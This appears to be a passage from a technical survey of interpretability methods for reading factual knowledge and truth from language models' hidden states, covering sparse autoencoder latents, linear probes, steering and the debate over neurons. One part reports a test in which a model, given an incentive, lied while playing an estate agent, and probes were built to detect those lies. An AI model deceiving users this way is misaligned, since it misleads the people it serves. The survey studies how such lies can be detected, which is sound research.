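Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents match the model's features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were active in 6% of the examples and others in only a few per million. They trained four kinds of SAE on these states, each with exactly 3,200 latents. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent.

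The artificial data may be harder or easier than real hidden states, but the bias towards frequent features follows from the loss. A feature that appears once in a million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training has little reason to spend a latent on it. One would therefore expect SAEs to supply latents for general properties, such as whether a name is familiar, more reliably than latents for a specialised fact. (In the same paper, SAEs with partly random weights came close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, which is a further reason for caution.)

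### Choosing a latent requires labels

For each token, the trained SAE outputs an activation for each of 73,728 unlabeled latents. To find a latent that indicates whether a model knows an entity, researchers run known and unknown entities through the model and compare each latent's activations on the two groups.

One rule compares how often the latent is active on known and unknown entities. If it is active on 90 of 100 known entities and 10 of 100 unknown ones, its separation score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A detector that labels an entity "known" whenever the latent is active would be right about 180 of the 200 entities, or 90%. Because this detector is only on or off, its AUROC is also 0.90. With groups of equal size, accuracy and AUROC both equal (1 + s)/2, where s is the separation score.

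A second rule compares the average activation in the two groups. This takes account of strength as well as frequency, but a few very large activations can dominate it. The t-statistic corrects for that by dividing the difference in means by its standard error:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀)

where μ, σ and n are the mean, standard deviation and size of each group. Suppose latent A is the one above, and always has the value 1 when it is active. Latent B is active on only 10 of the 100 known entities, with the value 20, and never on the unknown ones. It might respond to a single famous basketball team.

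| Rule | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in frequency | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Difference in means | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| t-statistic | 18.9 | 3.3 |

The difference in means picks latent B, which misses 90% of the known entities. The other two rules pick A. The frequency rule fails when a latent is active on every example but more strongly on one group. The latent's separation score is then zero, though its t-statistic can still be high.

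If a latent has to work in several domains, researchers can compute its score in each and keep the lowest. Suppose one latent scores 0.9 on players, 0.8 on films, 0.7 on songs and 0.3 on cities, while another scores about 0.6 on all four. The second is the safer choice for a fifth type of entity because its lowest score is higher, even though its average is lower. This method requires labeled examples in all four domains.

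All of these rules select the top-scoring latents from a very large number, so with few labels a latent may be selected by chance. Suppose all 73,728 latents were useless and each had a 50% chance of being active on any given entity. With 10 known and 10 unknown entities, each latent would have a probability of about 0.0002 of scoring 0.8 or more, so around 15 would do so. With 100 of each, the probability is so small that none would. Real latents are inactive on most tokens, which reduces the number of candidates, but researchers often search every layer, which increases it.

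In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this mistake to one in a well-known brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found, using a standard analysis, spots in its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes and SAEs, among other methods, have produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Scoring the chosen latent on fresh labelled examples removes the bias from its reported score, and repeating the search on a network with random weights shows whether training affected the result.

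Finding the right latent also requires a minimum number of labels. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, and singling out one of 73,728 equally plausible latents takes just over 16 bits. At least 17 labels are therefore necessary, and in practice many more, unless other evidence narrows the candidates. What the latents respond to might provide that evidence. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the passages on which it is most active, or by having a language model describe those passages. This takes no labels for the task, but the description can be wrong, and testing how well the latent detects what its name suggests requires labelled examples.

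### The known-entity and unknown-entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues carried out the founding study of this kind, using Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist. They asked each model to complete sentences about these attributes and labelled each entity known or unknown according to how many answers matched the database, allowing for small differences in spelling.

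"Do I Know This Entity?" used half of its entities to select latents, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. For each entity, it took the hidden state at the last token of the name, before any question about the entity could have an effect. It computed separation scores for every latent in every layer and ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four entity types. To avoid latents that respond to ordinary text, it excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

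The search produced one latent that is active on familiar names and another that is active on unfamiliar ones. Both did so across all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the first latent, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second. The scores rose through the early layers, peaked at about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off, which fits the idea that a model recognises a name before it retrieves facts about it.

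As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Here are the shares of titles on which each latent was active:

| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The pattern is in the expected direction for all three models. But the models can have learned about hardly any of these songs, and the unknown-entity latent still did not activate on 24–47% of them. Some of these failures may be due to older songs with the same titles. Even so, a single latent used alone as a detector would miss many unfamiliar names.

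A simpler explanation for the two latents is that they track how predictable a token is, since the last word of a famous title is usually easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text and found almost no correlation between the latents' activations and the probability of the token. The highest value was 0.067, for the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. That is weaker evidence against the simpler explanation than it appears, because the latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a correlation with something so rare is bound to be small. If the latent were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens that activate it are more predictable than the rest by almost 0.9 standard deviations. The unknown-entity latent in the same model had a correlation of zero, which is harder to reconcile with the simpler explanation. Comparing known and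 unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable would be a clearer test.

### Steering towards refusal or invention

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline a question because they lack the information. They steered the models by adding α times the latent's decoder direction to the hidden states at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

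When steered with the unknown-entity direction, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question for all four types of entity, and it declined to answer one about a well-known basketball player. With the known-entity direction, it refused slightly less often than without steering. In one example, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, after previously saying it couldn't help. Directions of ten randomly chosen latents served as a comparison.

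They also changed the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model normally relies on the direction, because it removes the model's own signal instead of adding an artificially strong one.

The researchers used values of α between 400 and 550, roughly twice the length of the hidden states. In one example, they asked the chat model where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, the model invented an answer, Berlin. It declined to answer when α was 200, 300 or 400, but at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 700 and above its replies became increasingly garbled. So the direction does affect refusal, but the effect doesn't steadily increase with α.

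The SAEs had been trained on the base models, before Google trained the chat versions to refuse. The directions also worked in the chat versions, which suggests that the later training used a mechanism the base models already had. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in the Llama model, steering with the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals at all.

The directions may work partly through attention. In the upper layers, certain attention heads copy attributes from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to the name of a known entity than to that of an unknown one. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each effect with those of ten random latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly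 more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered it more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent lowered attention more than nine of the random latents, so the latent that best separates two groups evidently doesn't always have the largest effect on the model.

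### A latent for likely errors

A model can recognize an entity and still answer questions about it incorrectly, so Ferrando and colleagues then searched for latents that predict errors. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model, and excluded questions it refused to answer. They labeled each answer "correct" or "incorrect" and took the hidden state from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Because they expected the two groups to differ more in how strongly latents activated than in how often, they ranked latents by the t-statistic, again taking the minimum across entity types. They left players out of the comparison because the model refused nearly all questions about them.

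On the test set, the top latent distinguished correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In general web text, it was active on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation or a man whose medical condition had not been disclosed. This makes the "unknown" latent a plausible name for it, and makes it less likely that the search had merely found a quirk of the dataset. The latent is moderately useful at best as a detector, since it ranks an error above a correct answer in about one of four such pairs.

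The search required many labels. The study started with 34,734 entities and used half of those that remained after labelling to pick out a handful of latents. The labels came automatically from Wikidata and string matching, which is possible for film directors and birthplaces but not for most of what people would like to check. The study did not repeat the search with smaller samples, so its results don't show how few labels would have been enough to find the same latents.

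### Labels for single facts

Labelling whole entities as known or unknown also leaves out the common case where a model knows some facts about an entity but not others, such as who directed a film but not when it came out. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) therefore labels single facts. Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and at least one wrong for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in the paper's dataset, or about half.

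The researchers began with 1,000 football players, films, cities and songs each, and gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They then checked how highly the model ranked the correct answer's tokens as possible next tokens, rather than reading its answer. They called a fact "known" if more of those tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. For Gemma 2 2B, this gave 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten facts.

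These labels are easy to produce but imprecise. A fact counts as known even if the correct token ranks 400th, although the model would almost never write that token. Facts whose tokens rank between the two bands get neither label, so the comparison covers only the extremes. The type of question may also affect the label. Any competent model will rank most recent years fairly high after "The release year of the movie Inception is", whether or not it knows the film, while an unusual surname may rank far down the list. Tamoyan and colleagues found that some of their sentence templates created misleading patterns, and removed those templates.

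They first searched Gemma Scope's latents using the same separation scores as Ferrando and colleagues. In Gemma 2 2B, the best latents for known facts were in layers 6 to 14, while latents for forgotten facts separated the groups less well and less consistently. Linear probes trained on the same hidden states showed a similar trend across layers, so the researchers used probes for the rest of the study and avoided needing an SAE for every model. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.896 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 on Gemma 2 9B. Because these scores are for probes rather than single latents, they do not show that SAEs improved on the 0.73 above, which also came from a different model and a different kind of label.

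Small changes to the text lowered the probes' accuracy only slightly. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 82.0% for the original sentences, about 80% with quotation marks around the name, and 79.1% when an unrelated sentence about a cat and a thunderstorm came first. Turning the fact into a question and placing it before the sentence lowered accuracy to 75.6%. Adding other facts about the same entity to the prompt caused the largest drop, to 65.0%. The extra facts may change what the model can recall, in which case the old labels no longer apply, or they may change the hidden state in ways that were absent from the probe's training data. This drop matters in practice because real documents usually contain several facts about the same subject.

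Tamoyan and colleagues also report that the signal grows with model size in Pythia, a family of open models built for such comparisons. The gain in accuracy over a simple baseline rose from zero at 70 million parameters to 0.120 at 12 billion. Much of the later rise came from the baseline, which fell from 0.822 to 0.674 because larger models recalled more of the facts, making the two groups more even in size. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on this balance, rose from 0.551 for the smallest model to 0.842 at 1.4 billion parameters but only to 0.846 at 12 billion, which looks more like a threshold than steady growth.

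### Do neurons need untangling at all?

SAEs became popular because a simpler method, reading individual neurons, seemed not to work. The feed-forward block in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the residual stream. Researchers can read these activations without any extra training. But Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network because many of them are polysemantic, which means they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, and SAEs were a way to undo it.

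In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to find those early examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread them. He attributes the messy neurons of InceptionV1 to problems with its architecture. With ordinary improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks a neuron that looks like a mixture has often branched out during training. One such neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

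Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron's function. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

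Two other groups came to similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In one Llama model, the same neuron adds the token "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually took changes to many of them, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

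Others are not persuaded. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear meaning, that is a lot to interpret for one token. inneratom-ai did not test the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

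If Cammarata is right, the main argument for training SAEs becomes weaker, and a team could search a model's own neurons for factual features instead. Doing so would save the 12 hours of computing per layer and avoid the reconstruction error. The results on entities would still hold, because they describe how the latents behave on known and unknown names and don't depend on a theory of why SAEs work. Linear probes would also be unaffected, since they need only a direction that separates the labels.

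Superposition in the residual stream would also remain. Hundreds of thousands of neurons write to a hidden state with only several thousand entries, so their vectors must overlap even if each neuron represents a single feature. Anyone reading facts from the residual stream would still have to separate these vectors with an SAE or a probe.

Even with clean neurons, researchers would still need labels to find the right neuron and measure how well it works. They might need fewer if neuron descriptions become good enough to choose by. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text without labelled examples, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained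 on labelled examples. Harmful text is also easier to detect than truth, because its topic and wording often reveal it, while a true sentence and a false one may differ by a single name.

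## Controlled experiments on true and false statements

Researchers write their own statements to separate truth from topic and wording. They take facts from a table, put each one into a sentence template, and make a false version by swapping in a value from another row. Labeling these statements takes almost no effort, and researchers can make one change at a time, such as adding the word "not", to see whether a probe still works.

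### The first classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) created a dataset for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that many later studies reuse. Its 6,084 statements cover cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. A typical pair of statements gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1 (true) and as 34 (false). ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

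Hidden states might encode whether a statement is true because this helps a model predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception, while after the true version it is more likely to discuss other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed in a one-layer toy model that this benefit to prediction can be enough to produce a linear encoding of truth. In their training data, true statements appeared next to other true statements and false ones next to false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, then slowly learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. This is one way a truth direction could arise, and their experiments on pretrained models are consistent with it.

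Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, was a small feed-forward network rather than a linear probe. It had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and more than a million weights in total. Its input was the hidden state at the last token from one of five layers of OPT-6.7b or Llama 2 7B, two open models from Meta. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

Probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B averaged 83% accuracy, ranging from 92% on cities to 69% on elements. Probes on the best layer of OPT-6.7b averaged 71%. When OPT was given a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true, it was right only about 54% of the time, so its hidden states held information missing from its answers. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training text covers cities and companies better than elements and animals. If so, the gap between topics comes from the language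 model, and more labelled statements would not close it.

They also shuffled the labels and trained the network again. It fitted 62.5% of the shuffled training labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones, and they concluded that it lacked the capacity to memorise the data. But a million weights are more than enough to memorise about 5,000 statements, so the poor fit is more likely due to the short training of five passes through the data.

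A second test used 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had fact-checked. At the best layer, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because it classified too many of the sentences as true. Using labels for 30% of the sentences (about 74) to choose a new cut-off raised accuracy to 71% without changing the classifier's weights. Asking GPT-4, a stronger model than OPT, whether the sentences were true was more accurate still, at 84%.

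### The word "not"

The classifier's training data contained almost no negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, an older open model with 60 layers, and tested it on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracies across the three late layers they tried.

| Training statements | Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
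|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, other topics | Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Affirmative, other topics | Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Affirmative, all topics, plus negations from the other of these two topics | Negated | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Five of the six results in the middle row are below chance. The results in the last row are still poor, although those classifiers had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

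The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. For the test on scientific facts, the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so getting them wrong added little to the classifier's training loss. The affirmative versions may even have done harm, because they paired almost the same words with the opposite label. The result shows that adding a small share of negations was not enough, but it is still unclear what a balanced set would do.

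The earlier example with two-entry hidden states shows how accuracy can fall below chance. The average true affirmative statement was at (1, 2) and the average false one at (−1, −2), which gave the difference-of-means direction (2, 4). If the average true negated statement is at (1, −2) and the average false one at (−1, 2), the first entry is still higher for true statements, but the second is now lower. The old probe gives the true negation a score of 1 × 2 + (−2) × 4 = −6 and the false one +6, so it misclassifies both.

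Adding an equal number of negated statements to the training set moves the mean of all true statements to (1, 0) and the mean of all false ones to (−1, 0), so the new direction is (2, 0). This direction ignores the second entry and gives true statements a score of +2 and false ones a score of −2, whether they are affirmative or negated. The LDA direction from the same example, (2, 1), gives true and false negated statements the same score of 0. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can therefore classify negated ones correctly, reverse them, or fail to separate them, depending on how much weight it gives the second entry.

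### Opposites and larger models

Marks and Tegmark responded with statements that were simpler and more varied in form. Besides cities and Spanish words, they used number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also paired each set with its opposite, for example cities with negated cities and "larger than" with "smaller than". They deliberately chose easy statements because, if a model does not know a fact, a failed probe is not evidence about how the model represents truth.

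How the models represented true and false statements depended on their size. In LLaMA-2-7B, comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated along a common direction. A similar change occurred across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. Affirmative and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in the early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

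Probes generally worked better on other datasets when trained on statements and their opposites. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since training on sentences with "not" helps a probe classify other sentences with "not". More strikingly, in the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with over 95% accuracy. The number and vocabulary statements differ in both topic and sentence structure, so a shared cue in the wording is unlikely to explain the result.

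Text probability is a more serious rival explanation, because true affirmative statements are usually also probable text. To test it, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 snippets of non-factual text to tell whether each ended in the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

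The same control complicates Marks and Tegmark's steering results. They added probe directions to the hidden states of Spanish statements and measured the effect on whether the model treated the statements as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement the same way as a true one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85. The direction from the likely and unlikely snippets, which has nothing to do with truth, scored 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because the true Spanish statements also tend to be more probable, but they left the question open. A dataset in which true statements are improbable would have been a stricter test of whether the model uses truth.

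### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the pattern with negations into a formula. They worked mainly with layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their scatter, and approximated each hidden state as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average state for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same when a statement is affirmative, but with negation it is reversed, so that false statements lie further along it than true ones. In the two-entry example, μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

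The product τp is +1 when the sentence names the right country, as in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when it names the wrong one. So t_P may just record whether the two names belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, which they called "close association", to explain their own plots. On this reading, a model first computes whether the city and country match, then combines the result with whether the sentence contains "not".

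Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions by least squares on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining one. The general direction classified affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but had close to zero accuracy on negated ones, as the formula implies. Two directions captured over 60% of the variation related to truth, and adding statements with "and" and "or" did not produce a third direction of similar importance. Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B showed the same two-dimensional structure.

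True and false statements about cities stayed separable even after the researchers removed both directions. This suggests that other cues track truth only within a single topic, and a probe trained on one topic probably relies partly on them. To address this, the researchers used equal numbers of statements from each topic.

For these tests they centred every dataset on its own average, including the one left out. This requires no labels, but it sets the cut-off correctly only if about half of the new statements are true. They therefore also built a complete classifier, TTPD, which projects a hidden state onto t_G and a polarity direction, corrects for sentence length, and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. On unseen topics it reached 93.9%, while ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.5%. For simple statements,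 then, the benefit came from the training data, and the two-dimensional method gave no further improvement.

The method did help on replies that LLaMA3-8B wrote while playing a role, such as an estate agent answering a buyer's question about bugs. Each of the 26 scenarios had two versions, only one of which gave the model an incentive to lie. TTPD classified 95% of the replies correctly and logistic regression 79%. (Later conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8% for a linear classifier.) The test was small, since one researcher sorted 208 replies by hand and the comparison used only the 104 that were clearly truthful or clearly lies.

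### How truth develops across layers

Poulis and colleagues measured the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share then declined. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

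This also explains why their probes trained on plain city statements ranked false negated statements above true ones in layers 4 to 10 but ranked them correctly in the middle layers. In the earlier layers, the model has matched the city with the country but has not yet accounted for the word "not". For simple facts, using a later layer can therefore remove the need for labelled negations in the training set, though the validation set still needs them.

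The account does not explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where it would predict success. They used an older model, the token before the full stop, a non-linear classifier and more varied statements, and any of these could be responsible.

### Counting and arithmetic

The statements so far require a model to recall one or two facts. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks of increasing difficulty to test statements that take more steps to check. The right-hand column shows how much of the variation among hidden states at layer 25 lies along the truth direction for each task.

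| Task | Statement | Training statements | Variation along truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | "The city of Paris is in France." | 1,116 | 17.0% |
| F1 | The same with "not" | 1,116 | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two city facts joined by "and" | 1,116 | 29.3% |
| F3 | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | 1,400 | 3.3% |
| F4 | One count over five cities | 1,400 | 1.1% |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | 1,400 | 1.1% |
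| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 700 | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 700 | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 700 | 0.5% |

Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect on F0 to F3 from the early or middle layers onwards. For arithmetic, F4 and F5, the signal appeared only in later layers. Single-step arithmetic became easy to classify there, but correct and incorrect equations with two or three operations remained heavily mixed. On F4, the AUROC was about 0.8.

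A model can solve the counting task F3 without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France, much as in F2. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, this shortcut stopped working and the score fell. Lengthening it to four and five cities made little further difference. All of these tasks require the same knowledge of where cities are, so the probes' lower scores came from the counting and not from missing facts.

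Labels from an easier task were also a poor substitute for labels from a harder one. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, barely better than guessing, while one trained on F4 itself had 0.82. Probes trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. The F4 result matters most for anyone hoping to use fewer labels, because the hidden states did contain the information, but the F3 probe had learned the wrong direction for F4. F4 needed its own labels even though it shared its topic, cities and most of its wording with F3.

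The low scores on the hardest tasks are more difficult to interpret. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could judge these statements correctly. A model of this size may be unable to verify (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 in one reading without writing down intermediate steps, which would leave nothing for a probe to find. The harder statements are also longer. Moreover, 700 examples are few for a probe with 4,096 weights when truth accounts for 1% or less of the variation. Poulis and colleagues used one training set size per task, so more labels might have raised the arithmetic scores. However, the same boundary between recalling and counting appeared in all four models they tested, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

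### Asking the model for a verdict

In most of these experiments, the model reads a statement without being asked to judge it. Poulis and colleagues obtained nearly orthogonal truth directions with a prompt that did ask for a judgement, putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Other wordings of the question, such as asking for TRUE or FALSE, gave directions close to those of the first question. Whether the prompt asked for a judgement mattered much more than the exact phrasing.

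Asking the model whether a statement was true made some probes generalize better. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the model only read the statements, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a verdict. For a probe trained on single-step arithmetic, the figure rose from 0.96 to 1.0. A plausible reason is that the model has to prepare the same kind of answer for sums and cities, so it represents the truth of both in the same part of its hidden states. If so, the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. That is not a drawback if the answer is right, but it leaves less reason to use the probe instead of the answer itself.

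Two controls narrow down the cause. When the prompt kept the question but omitted "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for plain statements, so the question alone was not enough. When the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright" replaced the question, the directions still moved, though less, and the probes transferred no better than before. Extra text can therefore shift a truth direction, but transfer improved only when the prompt included a request to judge the statement.

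Asking for a verdict did not help with the hard tasks. Probes trained on simpler tasks still failed on counting over longer lists, and with "Is the following correct?" a probe for three-step arithmetic scored only 0.59 on its own task. The gain also varied across model families. In the Gemma models, the question mostly helped probes trained on counting to transfer to simple facts.

### Plausible falsehoods

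A probe can look better than it is if the false statements are absurd. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, cite "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", from the original SAPLMA data, as a sentence hardly any model would write. They also object that rigid templates cover little of ordinary language, that some properties have only a few possible values (an element is a solid, a liquid or a gas), and that nobody had checked whether the model knew the facts.

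They first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same results. Then they built harder false statements. For each fact, they substituted each of the other values in the table and kept the statements to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true one, or a higher one. They dropped facts whose true version was not in the most likely 10% of all candidates, on the assumption that the model had not learned them. This is a rough test of knowledge, and they acknowledge that models often assign no higher probability to statements from their training data than to statements outside it.

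For layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the original statements fell from about 83% to 74% over the five topics. Accuracy barely changed for cities (92% to 89%) but dropped sharply for animals (79% to 58%), so much of the earlier success with animals probably came from absurd falsehoods. Training on the harder statements gave 77%, although there were only 1,570 of them, compared with 5,472 original statements on the same topics. The false statements were often more probable than the true ones, so text probability does not easily explain the remaining accuracy.

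Accuracy dropped more when the models wrote the sentences themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model the same quiz questions ten times, had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with the reference answers, and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. They then trained classifiers on these answers and tested them on questions from a quiz website left out of training. Accuracy at the best layers averaged 59% for Llama 2 7B and 58% for OPT-6.7b, and adjusting the cut-off didn't help. The classifiers were trained on the same kind of answers they were tested on, so a lack of labels in that format cannot explain the result.

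The choice of questions probably explains part of this result. Each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a classifier gained nothing by recognising which questions were hard. Recognising them would help in ordinary use, because models make more mistakes on hard questions. Answers that vary between attempts are also those on which the model has the least settled information. The 59% is therefore the accuracy on a deliberately difficult subset of answers from two small models from 2022 and 2023, and accuracy over all of a model's answers could be considerably higher. The 83% on the original statements is no better as a forecast of that accuracy, because those sentences make the task unusually easy.

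Better false statements would still leave a problem with the labels. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as being widely believed. The facts in a table of cities are both true and believed by nearly everyone, so a probe for either property would get the same score. Telling the two properties apart requires statements on which common belief is wrong. These are harder to collect and usually need an expert to label them, but they are also the cases where a tool that tracked truth would be most useful.

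## Experiments on the model's own knowledge and answers

In the controlled experiments, researchers supplied a finished statement and used a probe to classify it as true or false. Someone who wants to extract facts from a model usually has only a name, such as that of a county or a song, or an answer the model has just written, which may be wrong.

### Reading values from hidden states

Buckmann and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the number the model wrote next and the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 25 of 32. They then trained a ridge regression to predict published figures from the hidden states. The largest datasets covered 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed US firms. For the counties, they tested the regression only on states absent from its training data, so it could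 not succeed by learning each state's average.

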